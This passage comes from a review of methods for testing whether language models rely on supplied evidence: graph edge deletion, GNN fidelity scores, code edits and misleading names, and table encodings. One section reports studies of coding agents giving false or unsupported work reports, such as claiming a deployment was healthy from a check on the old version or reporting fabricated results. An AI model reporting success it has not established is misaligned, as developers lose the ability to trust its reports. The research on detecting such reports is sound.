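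The right-hand column is more informative. With the wrong graph, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer unaided and 0.006 on the rest. A model that correctly answers one of the remaining questions when given the right graph is therefore almost certainly relying on it. This shows reliance on the graph as a whole but not on particular edges, because Canedo never deleted a single edge from an answer path.

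It is less clear whether a wrong graph stops models from using what they know. The score was 0.068 lower with the wrong graph than with no graph, but the prompts also differed. With no graph (0.299), the model was simply told to answer to the best of its knowledge, whereas the prompt for the other two figures in that column allowed it to combine the supplied information with its own. GPT-5 even scored higher with the wrong graph (0.387) than with none (0.334). Unrelated facts are unlikely to have helped it, so the change of prompt probably had some effect.

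### The finding that Canedo retracted

A similar mismatch had earlier led Canedo to conclude that graphs harm reasoning on hard questions. The original comparison gave the models a graph and told them to use only the supplied facts, then removed both the graph and the restriction. The graph appeared to lower F1 by 0.082 on questions with three relations, or "hops", and by 0.338 on four-hop questions.

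The models without a graph had an advantage because they could answer from memory. When Canedo applied the restriction in both conditions, the graph raised F1 by 0.809 on one-hop questions, 0.521 on two-hop questions and 0.268 on three-hop questions. The gain on four-hop questions was 0.147, but there were only 12 of them, so it could be due to chance. Canedo therefore retracted the finding. A removal test has to keep the instructions and the rest of the evidence the same, even if an instruction to use the supplied facts seems pointless when there are none.

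A graph may still do harm in some cases, despite the retraction. When the models could use their own knowledge alongside the graph, they scored 0.120 lower on four-hop questions than they did with the plain instruction and no graph. The prompts differed in this comparison too, so it doesn't establish whether the graph caused the drop either.

Another reason the two scores for the correct graph, 0.579 and 0.627, are not comparable is that the restrictive prompt also required a fixed answer format, which the scoring program could read more easily. Depending on how the program handled free-form answers, the restriction appeared either to lower the score by 0.045 or to raise it by 0.039, and both differences were statistically significant.

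### Citations that worsened while answers did not

Replacing the triples around the answer path slightly lowered another score, which Canedo calls "evidence faithfulness", from 0.914 to 0.888. This score is only the share of cited triples that match a triple in the prompt. A model could cite any supplied triple and get credit, so the score doesn't measure whether the cited triples support the answer or whether the model relied on them.

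Canedo's explanation is that the models cited irrelevant triples more often but still got their answers from the path. This explains why the answers stayed steady, but it doesn't fully explain the lower score, because the imported triples were also in the prompt and citing them should have counted as a match. Perhaps the models sometimes cited true facts from memory. Those citations would have matched while the facts were among the 50 triples, but not after Canedo replaced those triples. Canedo didn't test this.

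Answer and citation scores also diverged when Canedo encoded the same triples in seven ways, including ordinary sentences, a table and several computer formats. Turtle, one of the computer formats, had the highest answer score and the lowest citation score, 0.796. Five of the encodings had answer scores between 0.580 and 0.589. The other two, JSON-LD and RDF/XML, scored 0.503 and 0.495. They identified relations only by Wikidata's codes, so a model had to know that P166 means "award received". The missing names probably explain most of the gap, but Canedo didn't test those formats with names added.

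The gap between the best and worst encodings was 0.234 on one-hop questions and 0.036 on three-hop questions. This and any other difference between short and long questions in the study could come from the benchmarks rather than the length of reasoning, because all the one- and two-hop questions came from LC-QuAD 2.0 and all the longer ones came from QALD. The benchmarks differ in more than question length. For example, the supplied graph contained every correct answer for 76 of 82 LC-QuAD questions but only 16 of 43 QALD questions.

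Canedo also built the graphs from the known correct queries rather than with a search system, which would sometimes miss part of the path. Some graphs were still useless. For example, the graph for a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried contained facts about Alexander von Humboldt and the racing driver Jenson Button.

### Cutting one edge

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, did delete single edges. They prepared five versions of the graph for each of 4,028 Wikidata questions and kept the question and its four answer options the same. One of their examples asks which currency the country whose capital is Paris uses. These are the results for a baseline that always gave the model evidence from the graph:

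| Version of the graph | Expected answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Euro | 60.90 |
| One edge on the path deleted | Insufficient information | 54.57 |
| Similar things added, such as a former currency | Euro | 59.29 |
| Well-connected but irrelevant things added | Euro | 59.93 |
| Answer replaced | French franc | 42.38 |

The additions lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, which fits Canedo's finding that irrelevant triples do little harm. The last row is a substitution test, and guessing would give 25%. To measure reliance with this test, one would also need to know how often the model chose the French franc when the graph was intact.

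Accuracy on the cut graphs is harder to interpret. Another system that Pham and colleagues tested reached 69.86% on them but only 31.33% on intact graphs, apparently because it often chose "insufficient information" whether or not anything was missing. About 99% of the cut graphs also contained the label "Unknown", so a model could have used that word to choose the expected answer without tracing the path.

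A path with a missing edge can still look like good evidence. When Pham and colleagues added notes on which facts were relevant, accuracy rose from 62.76% to 69.02% on intact graphs but fell from 55.41% to 47.39% on graphs with missing edges. The remaining facts were still relevant to the question, so pointing them out probably encouraged the model to answer when it should have declined.

A path can also combine edges from the prompt with edges from a model's memory. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) told models, for example, that excessive rain makes deserts expand, then asked whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. To answer, the model has to use the supplied edge and add the link from deserts to cacti itself. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored at least 90% when the supplied edge agreed with their stored knowledge, but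 close to 50%, the chance level, when the two conflicted. Newer models may do better. If a model succeeds, a citation of the supplied edge is accurate but omits the edge from memory.

All these tests change the graph. *When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the graph as it is and tells the model to assume that its previous answer was wrong because the evidence was poor. This tests how the model responds to doubt, which may help to estimate how confident it should be, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on any particular edge.

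### Fidelity scores for graph neural networks

Edge deletion has a longer history in tests of graph neural networks, which take a graph as input directly instead of reading it as text. In each layer, every node updates its state using numerical messages from its neighbours. A common task is to classify a molecule, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. An explanation method then identifies the edges that supposedly led to the classification.

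Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, set out the two standard scores for such an explanation. Write $G$ for the graph, $S$ for the edges the explanation names, and $P(y \mid G)$ for the probability that the network gives to class $y$. Averaged over many graphs, the scores are

$$\text{Fid}_+ = P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid G \setminus S)$$

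$$\text{Fid}_- = P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid S)$$

$\text{Fid}_+$ is a removal score for all the named edges together, and it should be high. $\text{Fid}_-$ is how much probability the network loses when it has only the named edges, and it should be low. This tests sufficiency, but the baseline is the full graph rather than no evidence. An explanation that names every edge gets the best possible scores on both, so the scores mean little unless the explanation is small.

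The main objection to these scores is that deletion produces graphs unlike any in the network's training data. In a standard set of molecules called MUTAG, a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms makes a molecule likely to cause mutations. If an explanation consists of this group, computing $\text{Fid}_-$ means running the network on a fragment with two edges, although it was trained only on much larger molecules. A bad score may mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that the network classifies small fragments poorly.

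Zheng and colleagues measured how serious this is by damaging correct explanations by known amounts and checking whether the scores got worse as the damage increased. For $\text{Fid}_+$, a perfect rank correlation with the damage would be −1. With a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of network, the correlation was −0.190 on MUTAG and 0.229 on the artificial dataset Tree-Cycles. When they deleted a random tenth of the edges named in the explanation at a time, which kept the graphs closer to normal, the correlations became −1.000 and −0.990. The remedy failed completely for another type of network on the Tree-Grid dataset, where the correlation was 1.000, meaning that the scores rose with the damage.

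The "correct" explanations in this comparison are the patterns that determine the class, but a network does not have to use them. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) gives the example of a network that distinguishes graphs with pattern A from graphs with pattern B. The network could look only for B and answer "A" by default. It would then not use pattern A, so an explanation method that did not identify A would be right.

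Another remedy is to retrain the network on graphs with the edges already deleted, so that such graphs are familiar to it. *GInX-Eval* (2023) does this and reports that some explanation methods are no better than choosing edges at random. On all but one of the datasets with known explanations, deleting random edges lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the correct ones. However, retraining produces a different network, so its accuracy shows whether the deleted edges held information that the remaining ones lack, not whether the original network relied on them.

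*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) points out that "deleting an edge" can mean two things, even with a fixed network. The tester can delete the edge and let the network recalculate everything that depends on the number of edges, or keep the edge and set its message to zero. Suppose a node averages North's two repair costs, 40 and 60, to get 50, and the 60 is for the lorry. If the tester deletes the lorry's edge, the average becomes 40. If the tester sets its message to zero, the node still divides by two and gets 20. If the node added the costs instead of averaging them, both methods would give 40.

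Di Mauro and colleagues ranked edges by importance using each kind of deletion, removing the edge or silencing its message, then scored both rankings using each kind. As a control, they included nine networks that add up messages, for which the choice should make no difference, and the results agreed to within 0.00001. They also tested networks that weight messages by the number of neighbours or by attention, which gave 11 usable combinations of network type and dataset. In 10 of these, the comparison between the two rankings depended on the kind of deletion used for scoring. In 9, each ranking scored better under the kind of deletion that had produced it. Both kinds are valid, but removing the edge shows what the network would do if the relation were absent, while silencing it shows whether the message mattered with everything else in place.

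Some graph neural networks produce an explanation along with each classification. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, report that such a network can classify as accurately as possible while its explanations have nothing to do with how it reaches its answers, and that most faithfulness scores can fail to detect this. Post-rationalized citations have the same problem. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) mainly compares explanations with human annotations. This avoids the trouble with deletion, but agreement with people doesn't measure reliance, whether the evidence is a graph, a document or a table.

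### Other routes, missing edges and overall shape

Graphs often contain several paths to the same answer, and some of them don't justify it. *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks which film with a character named Woodson starred the rapper Tupac. The answer is *Gridlock'd*. One path reaches the film through his acting role and another through a music recording. A model that followed the recording would give the correct answer for a reason unrelated to the question. As with redundant passages, if the answer stays the same after the acting path is deleted, that doesn't show which path the model originally used. Changing the film at the end of one path would help, because only a model that follows that path should give the new title.

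A missing edge is also ambiguous. It can mean that the relation doesn't hold (the closed-world assumption) or that nobody has recorded it (the open-world assumption). When the tester deletes the edge from North to its lorry, the correct total is 40 only if the graph is complete. Otherwise the graph shows only that North spent at least 40, and the model should decline to give a total. Pham and colleagues scored every cut graph on the open-world reading, with "insufficient information" as the only correct answer. A model that treated the graph as complete would be marked wrong even if its answer depended on the deleted edge. A tester who wants to measure reliance should therefore count any change from 100, and one who wants to measure whether the model handles the gap correctly should state in the prompt whether the graph is complete.

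Some answers depend on the shape of the whole graph. Di Mauro and colleagues built a task in which every graph contains two identical small patterns, and the network has to classify them as near each other or far apart. Both classes contain the same patterns, so detecting them isn't enough to tell the classes apart. Each layer passes messages one edge further, and the average accuracy of one type of network rose from 62% with two layers to 100% with five.

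If the patterns are near each other, deleting an edge on the shortest path between them may change the correct answer from "near" to "far". If they are far apart, deleting edges can't change the correct answer, because it can't shorten the distance. "Far" is correct because there is no short route between the patterns, and a tester can check whether the answer relies on that absence only by adding such a route.

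## How is reliance on code tested?

A tester who alters a program can find the new correct answer by running it, as with a database query. After deleting an edge from a graph, the tester has to work out the new answer, and may first have to decide whether the graph is complete.

Code is evidence both as text that people read, including the names and comments programmers write for each other, and as a program that a computer runs. The name `north_repairs` suggests what the depot function is for, but the function would still return 100 if someone renamed it `north_fuel` or added a comment calling it a fuel total.

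Running the function shows whether it returns 100 for these four records. A claim about every possible list of records would need a proof, because no number of runs covers them all. Running the function also doesn't show how someone arrived at 100. They may have guessed from the function's name and the costs, or copied the output of an earlier run. A copied answer depends on the code's behaviour but not on its text.

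### One edit that should change the answer and one that shouldn't

To find out whether a model has read the function, a tester can prevent it from running code and try two edits. Renaming the function `north_fuel` is a meaning-preserving change, so the answer should stay at 100. Replacing `kind == "repair"` with `kind != "repair"` is a meaning-changing edit, the equivalent for code of a substitution test. The function then adds up North's other costs and returns 30. Four imaginary readers would respond like this:

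| Version of the function | Works through the code | Goes by the function's name | Repeats a remembered 100 | Reports fuel whenever name and condition clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Renamed `north_fuel` (correct answer 100) | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Condition changed to `!=` (correct answer 30) | 30 | 100 | 100 | 30 |

The reader who repeats a remembered answer passes the renaming test, as would anyone who ignores the code. The reader in the last column passes the other test without working through the code. Only the first reader in the table passes both. The tester should make the edits separately, because a function with both edits returns 30 and has a name that suggests 30.

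Some models pass tests that use meaning-changing edits but fail tests that use only meaning-preserving ones. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether pairs of short Python programs would always produce the same output. Half of the 4,500 pairs differed only by meaning-preserving changes, and the other half also had one meaning-changing edit, such as swapping `+` with `-`. GPT-4.1-nano was right about 99.33% of the pairs that differed in meaning but only 11.64% of the equivalent ones, because it called nearly every pair different.

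Noticing a difference is easier than finding its cause. Mistral-Small-24B judged 94.71% of all pairs correctly but identified the edit responsible in only 54.44% of the pairs that differed. GPT-OSS-120B scored 98.16% and 97.07% on the same two tasks. The models saw both versions side by side, so the experiment measures how well they compare programs and doesn't directly test what a model relies on when it answers a question about a single program.

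Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, combine the two kinds of edit to catch wrong explanations of bug fixes. They alter the faulty program, ask the model to explain how to fix the altered version, and then ask whether that explanation also applies to the original. It should apply only if the edit preserved the bug. Of the explanations the method flagged, 92% were wrong, and it caught 64% of all the wrong ones. The researchers acknowledge that it can miss errors when a model consistently defends the same mistake. Because the method detects only incorrect explanations, it can also miss a correct one that the model made up after producing the fix.

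### Which changes preserve meaning

Research on code models has concentrated on changes that preserve the code's meaning. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs are related as they should be when the correct output for each input is unknown. For example, a program that computes sines should return the same value for $x$ and $\pi - x$. With code models, testers rename variables, insert code that never runs, reorder statements, or replace a `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop, and the model's output should stay the same. All 45 studies tested robustness, meaning how stable the output is, but a model that ignored the code would also be perfectly stable.

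Whether a change to a program preserves meaning depends on the question. Asgari and colleagues describe tests of type inference, where a model has to work out what kind of value a variable holds. The testers changed whole numbers in the program. Changing the lorry's cost from 60 to 75 alters the depot total, but the cost is still a whole number, so the correct answer about its type stays the same.

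Even renaming a variable can change what a program does, because some programs look up their own variables by name as they run. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, point out that in such programs even a method that never runs can affect behaviour. They checked their 14 kinds of change by running about 43,000 tests from three software projects on the rewritten code, and every test gave the same outcome as before. This is strong evidence that the rewritten code is equivalent, but not proof, because tests cover only part of what a program can do.

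### Finding the statements a result depends on

A tester also needs to know which lines matter. Software engineers have two established methods for this, program slicing and mutation testing.

Mark Weiser introduced program slicing around 1980. A slice consists of the statements that can affect a chosen variable at a chosen point in the program. Finding it means working backwards from that point, adding every statement that supplies a value and every condition that controls whether such a statement runs. Suppose the depot function also counted the records in a variable called `seen` and printed the count. The slice for the returned total would contain the line that sets `total` to 0, the loop, the condition and the addition, but not the lines that update and print `seen`.

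This is a static slice, which covers every possible input, whereas a dynamic slice covers a single run. The dynamic slice for the run that returns 100 contains the additions of 40 and 60 and the checks that allowed them. It omits the check that rejected the South record, even though the total would be 170 if that record's site were North. The provenance of a table total omits rejected records in the same way.

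In mutation testing, programmers make small changes to a program to see whether its tests fail. An altered program, or mutant, that passes every test reveals something the tests don't check. The method can also show which parts of the depot function affect its result. Changing `site == "North"` to `site != "North"` gives 70, changing `and` to `or` gives 200, and changing `+=` to `-=` gives −100. But replacing `kind == "repair"` with `kind != "fuel"` still gives 100, because these records contain only repairs and fuel. A model that misread the condition this way would give the right answer until someone added a North record of another kind, such as road tax.

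Both methods identify what the program's result depends on, which can differ from what a model's answer depends on. A tester can still use them to choose what to edit. Edits inside the slice that change the output should also change the model's answer, and edits outside it can serve as a control. If changing `seen += 1` to `seen += 2` changes a model's answer from 100, the answer depends on something other than the calculation.

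### Misleading names

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) used renaming to measure how far language models go by names. Their framework, Face/Off, presents the same program with its original names, with similar names, with placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, or with names taken from an unrelated program. One task was to decide whether a short description matched the code, where guessing gives 50%. These are three of the four models' accuracies:

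| Model | Original names (%) | Similar names | Placeholders | Unrelated program's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.26 | 84.65 | 79.73 | 67.89 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.96 | 91.77 | 87.56 | 70.61 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.52 | 86.58 | 85.26 | 73.08 |

Most of the loss came from rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 76.51% of them with the original names but only 39.18% with the unrelated program's names.

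This drop could mean that the names misled the models, or only that strange names confused them. To find out, Shen and colleagues gave each model two descriptions, one of the actual program and one of the program that had supplied the names. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 98.98% of the time both with the original names and with placeholders, but only 76.11% of the time with the other program's names. Llama and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 showed the same pattern, falling to 73.27% and 78.66%. GPT-3.5-turbo fell to 52.39%, close to guessing. Replacing the names with placeholders barely affected the three stronger models, so the misleading names must have led them to choose the wrong description.

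High accuracy with placeholders doesn't prove that the models followed the program's logic, because the names of outside functions can still reveal the program's purpose. Shen and colleagues left those names in place because the snippets don't define the functions. In a further experiment, they moved the names away from the lines that used them. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the matching task was then 75.51%, compared with 79.34% for a control with a similar block of extra code.

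Names also influenced the code that models wrote. When models had to complete a partly written function, names from an unrelated program reduced the share of correct completions by 17 to 34% relative to the original names. In one case, GPT-3.5-turbo was given the start of a function that calculates mean absolute deviation, with names from a function called `even_odd_count`, and it wrote code that counts even and odd numbers. Placeholders did less harm than similar names in this task, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 improved slightly with them, from 86.22% to 89.37%. Misleading names did much more harm when models searched for code by description. CodeBERT, a small model from 2020, scored 93.05 out of 100 with the original names and 37.06 with misleading ones.

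Warning the models that names might have changed, and telling them to substitute neutral ones before answering, closed only part of the gap.

The type-inference control gave a very different result. Shen and colleagues selected 317 variables whose type is clear from the surrounding code, and renamed only the variable in question. Accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. They conclude that names matter less when the code nearby is enough to determine the answer. That is plausible, but part of the difference from the main experiments may come from renaming one variable instead of all of them, which left every other name in the program informative.

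All the models in Face/Off are several generations old. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini had long been superseded by September 2026.

### Results on newer models

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) gave newer models short Python functions and asked what each would return for a given input. They replaced the functions' names with random ones from popular software projects, and ran the code to confirm that the output stayed the same. In separate tests, they changed only the input, or rewrote the code in other ways that preserved its meaning, such as swapping loop types.

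| Model | Original code (%) | Renamed | Rewritten | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20 | 93.88 | 87.92 | 96.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.24 | 75.75 | 76.40 | 79.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24 | 98.37 | 95.79 | 99.36 |

Gemini 3 Pro's results are good evidence that it works out answers from the code. For 97.16% of the programs, it correctly predicted the outputs for all ten new inputs, which it could hardly have done from names or memory.

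GPT-5.2 probably wasn't severely misled by names, despite its large drop in accuracy. New inputs lowered its accuracy by about 20 points even with every name unchanged. When Spiess and colleagues added instructions about data types and errors to the prompt, its accuracy on the original programs and inputs also fell, to 76.17%, almost exactly its score on the altered ones. So GPT-5.2 scored around 99% only when the program, the input and the prompt all matched the published benchmark. One explanation is that it had seen the benchmark in training, remembered many of the answers, and could work out only about three quarters of them from the code. Spiess and colleagues inspected some of the errors it made with the new prompt and found that it sometimes predicted crashes that don't happen, but most of that drop remains unexplained. They also used each model's default settings, so the models may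 have differed in how much they reasoned before answering.

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write tests for programs. For each model, they kept only the programs for which all of its tests passed. They then made some edits that preserved a program's meaning and others that changed it, and asked a fresh copy of the model to write tests for each new version. On average, 78.9% of these tests passed after meaning-preserving edits and 66.5% after meaning-changing ones.

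The fall from 100% to 78.9% can't all be due to the edits. Models don't write the same tests each time, so some tests would have failed on a second attempt even if the program had stayed the same. This matters most for models that rarely wrote a perfect set, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to try 2,155 Python programs to reach its quota. Haroon and colleagues don't report a second attempt on unchanged programs, so the size of this effect is unknown. But the same selection affects both kinds of edit, so the meaning-preserving edits can serve as a control. The 12.4-point difference between the two kinds is a fairer estimate of how often the models missed a change in meaning, though it may be low because the meaning-preserving edits altered more lines.

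Of the 23,977 tests that failed after an edit that changed what the program does, 99% passed on the original program. One program counted the distinct strings in a list, and the edit made it skip the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and expected the answer 10, but the edited program returned 9. Haroon and colleagues attribute such failures to memory of similar programs from training. A model could also make this mistake with a program it had never seen, if it worked out the program's purpose from the other lines and either missed the edit or took it for a bug.

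Mahmud and colleagues studied coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. They tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, in two agent programs on 54 real software issues. They ran each agent repeatedly on both the original and the rewritten code, a control that Haroon and colleagues lacked. Their changes to the code included decoys, such as unused methods named after terms in the issue. The share of issues resolved fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. The drops may be small partly because an agent can run the code to correct a misreading. Token costs rose by as much as 23%.

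The researchers had to limit how many files received decoys because otherwise agents often noticed the strange code and restored the repository to its earlier state.

A few researchers have looked inside models. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognize a variable's role, such as accumulating a sum as `total` does. Renaming the variables, which preserves the code's meaning, hardly affected the probes. When an edit changed the meaning by removing a variable's role, the probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81 to 88% of pairs. But in yes-or-no classification, they still attributed the role to 68 to 71% of the edited variables. Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present in the model, and the model might not use it to answer.

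### Names as evidence

A programmer who called a function `north_repairs` almost certainly meant it to add up North's repairs. Shen and colleagues stress that their results don't make names unhelpful, and cite research in which descriptive names helped people find faults faster. If a snippet calls a function defined elsewhere, the function's name may be the only evidence of what it does. But *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) describes being confidently misled by names as a known human failure, and finds that misleading names also increase models' high-confidence errors.

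On this view, relying on names is a mistake only when they conflict with the program, and even then it depends on the question. The edited depot function returns 30 whatever its name, but the name is good evidence that it should return 100, which makes the `!=` look like a bug. If it is a bug, a test that expects 100 would expose it by failing. Haroon and colleagues told their models to base the tests entirely on the supplied code and make sure they passed, so expecting the old result was an error in their experiment, though it might not be in ordinary programming.

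This reply is convincing about the quality of the answer, but not about citations. Suppose a model reports that the function adds up North's repairs and cites the line with the condition, but took the claim from the function's name. The citation is unfaithful even when the name and the condition agree, and a developer who trusted it would wrongly believe that the model had checked the condition.

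### Agents that report their own test runs

A developer may accept a coding agent's work after reading only its report that all tests pass. That report relies on the program's behaviour only if the agent ran the tests and their results led it to write that they passed.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 agent reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). They call such claims "unfaithful", but they measured whether the records supported them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

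Agents made many of these claims after actually running a check. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. Another agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line with the number of files checked, 236, and reported "All clean". A third reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the old version.

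The agents probably did base these reports on the runs, but the runs didn't establish what the agents claimed, just as praise of Berlin's night-life didn't establish the answer drawn from it. Comparing reports with records can't detect the opposite problem, an agent that would report success whatever the tests showed, because its report would count as faithful whenever the tests passed.

Logs can show whether an agent ran code before reporting its results. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares agents' final messages with their command logs and counts cases where an agent claims that tests pass without having run any. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps with readable logs. Agents that carry out research seem less dependable. *Beyond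 fabrication* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. Even when an agent does run the code, it may not use the output, just as a model may not read a document it retrieves.

To show that a model relied on the result of running code, and not just that it had the opportunity to, the tester has to change the result. *Truthgate* (2026) comes close to this. It gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly because one test contradicted the others. The experimenters logged every change to the files and reran the original tests themselves. The model didn't hide a failure in any of the 36 runs. In the 12 runs where the prompt banned editing the tests and told the model to say so if they could not all pass, it reported the failure every time. A model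 that always claimed success would not have done this. But the model could also have noticed the contradiction by reading the tests, so its reports may have relied on the text of the code rather than the results of running it.

A stricter test would leave the code alone and change only the output the agent sees. If 42 tests pass, the tester could alter the output to show 41 passes and one failure, and do the same each time the agent reruns the tests. A report based on the output should then mention the failure. If the report still gives 42 passes, the agent must have got that number from somewhere else. As a control, the tester could change a detail that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as how long the tests took.

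If a failure is added to the test output, an agent that investigates may find nothing wrong with the code and suspect the output. Changing the number of passing tests from 42 to 43 is less likely to make it suspicious. If the agent then reports 43, it took the number from the output, though it might have declared the work finished whatever the number was.

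## Does a test made for one evidence type work on another?

A tester can edit the evidence, rerun the system and compare the answers in much the same way for a test log as for a table. The edit might change 42 to 43 in the log, or a repair cost from 60 to 75 in the table. Other tools depend more on the type of evidence they were designed for. Most support checkers were trained on prose, and a model that can report what it relied on may have learned to do so for only one kind of source. Several studies from 2026 tried such tools on other types of evidence.

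### Support checkers trained on prose

Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, compared support checkers on code, documents and the output of developers' tools, such as test failures and search results. A checker gets a request, the evidence and a finished answer, and has to mark the exact words that the evidence doesn't support. To know which words those were, the researchers planted the errors themselves:

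1. They started from a correct answer. For code, this was the accepted fix for a real bug. For the other new sources, a language model wrote an answer from the evidence.
2. A language model proposed one or two small replacements, such as swapping a real function's name for a plausible name that doesn't exist.
3. A program made the replacements and recorded their positions.
4. Automatic checks discarded flawed attempts, for instance if the invented name already occurred in the evidence. About half of the attempts on code survived.

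Their main score, span-F1, combines the share of flagged characters that are wrong with the share of wrong characters that the checker flagged. These are some of the results on code:

| Checker | Training for this task | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large | Prose | 0.112 | 0.373 | 0.172 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | None | 0.132 | 0.589 | 0.216 |
| LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base | All sources | 0.619 | 0.430 | 0.508 |
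| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | All sources | 0.596 | 0.609 | 0.602 |

The gap between 0.172 and 0.602 can't all be due to training data, because the lower-scoring checker labels each word of the answer and the higher-scoring one writes out the unsupported phrases. The mmBERT checker also labels words, so its score of 0.508 is a closer comparison with 0.172, and the gap is still large. Some of that gap may come from training on errors planted by the same method as those in the test. The test code came from different projects than the training code, but the planted errors may have a recognizable style.

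Another prose checker, MiniCheck, judges whole answers, and it flagged every code answer. Half of the answers contained errors, so flagging everything gave it a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.67, the highest of the four ready-made checkers of this kind. But its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faulty and on correct answers, was 0.500, which is chance.

According to the model card for LettuceDetect's *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b*, the checker in the bottom row of the table, a generated patch is not literally present in the context. Suppose someone asks a model to repair the depot function, which wrongly contains `kind != "repair"`. The evidence contains the request and the faulty line, and the correct answer replaces `!=` with `==`. No line of the evidence matches the answer, and the nearest one contradicts it. The new line is still supported in the sense that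 it fulfils the request and uses only names that exist. Kovács and colleagues therefore judged wrong or unrequested behaviour mostly against the request, and invented names against the project's code and its libraries. They also had to add definitions from other files to the evidence, because a checker can't tell whether a function is real or invented if it can't see the definition.

This explanation doesn't cover everything. An answer about tool output mostly restates what the output shows, yet gpt-oss-120b, a general model not trained for the task, scored 0.331 on tool output. It scored 0.602 to 0.666 on the three new document sources and 0.177 on code. Perhaps tool output is hard because it is long and full of similar-looking values.

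The jointly trained checker, however, is evidence that one tool can check support across these types if it has suitable training and gets the evidence it needs. This small model, given the same basic instructions for every source, scored between 0.574 and 0.866 on all seven sources. On RAGTruth, a standard prose benchmark, it also detected faulty answers slightly better than the prose-trained LettuceDetect-large, with an F1 of 81.8 against 79.2. It may, though, have learned a separate rule for each evidence type.

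The checker's lowest span-F1 was 0.574, on RAGTruth, a set of model-written answers in which people marked the errors by hand. These natural errors in prose were harder to locate than the planted errors in code, so the results on code may overstate how well the checker would find real mistakes.

None of these scores measures reliance on the evidence. The bug fixes come from public projects, so a coding model could have memorized one in training, and the checker would probably still pass it.

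### The same table as Markdown, JSON or an image

In *Beyond Document Grounding*, the content changes along with the evidence type. Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *VITAB-A*, held the content fixed and changed only the encoding. They presented 200 tables as Markdown, as JSON and as images, and gave models two separate tasks. In one, the model answered a question about the table. In the other, it received the question with its correct answer and had to name the supporting cells by spreadsheet coordinates, such as B3. These are average accuracies for four small open models of about 4 billion parameters:

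| | Markdown (%) | JSON (%) | Image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the question | 55.08 | 55.16 | 48.66 |
| Naming the right cells | 25.55 | 0.88 | 33.89 |
| Naming the right row | 71.63 | 5.93 | 61.04 |
| Naming the right column | 30.03 | 26.15 | 44.20 |

The models answered equally well from Markdown and JSON, so they could evidently read the JSON, but they almost never named the right cells in it. Alqurnawi and colleagues suggest that a model has to reconstruct the layout of rows and columns from JSON's nested text, whereas an image preserves it.

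The format of the required citation may matter as much. In the depot table, the lorry's repair cost is in cell D3, counting the header as row 1. In JSON, the same cost appears in the second record of a list:

```json
[
  {"Site": "North", "Vehicle": "van",   "Kind": "repair", "Cost": 40},
  {"Site": "North", "Vehicle": "lorry", "Kind": "repair", "Cost": 60}
]
```

A model that counts records would answer D2, which names the right column but the wrong row. This would fit the results, since JSON is the only encoding in which the models found columns more often than rows. The researchers say they added row and column labels to every version, which should have made counting unnecessary, but a mismatch between those labels and the expected coordinates would produce the same error.

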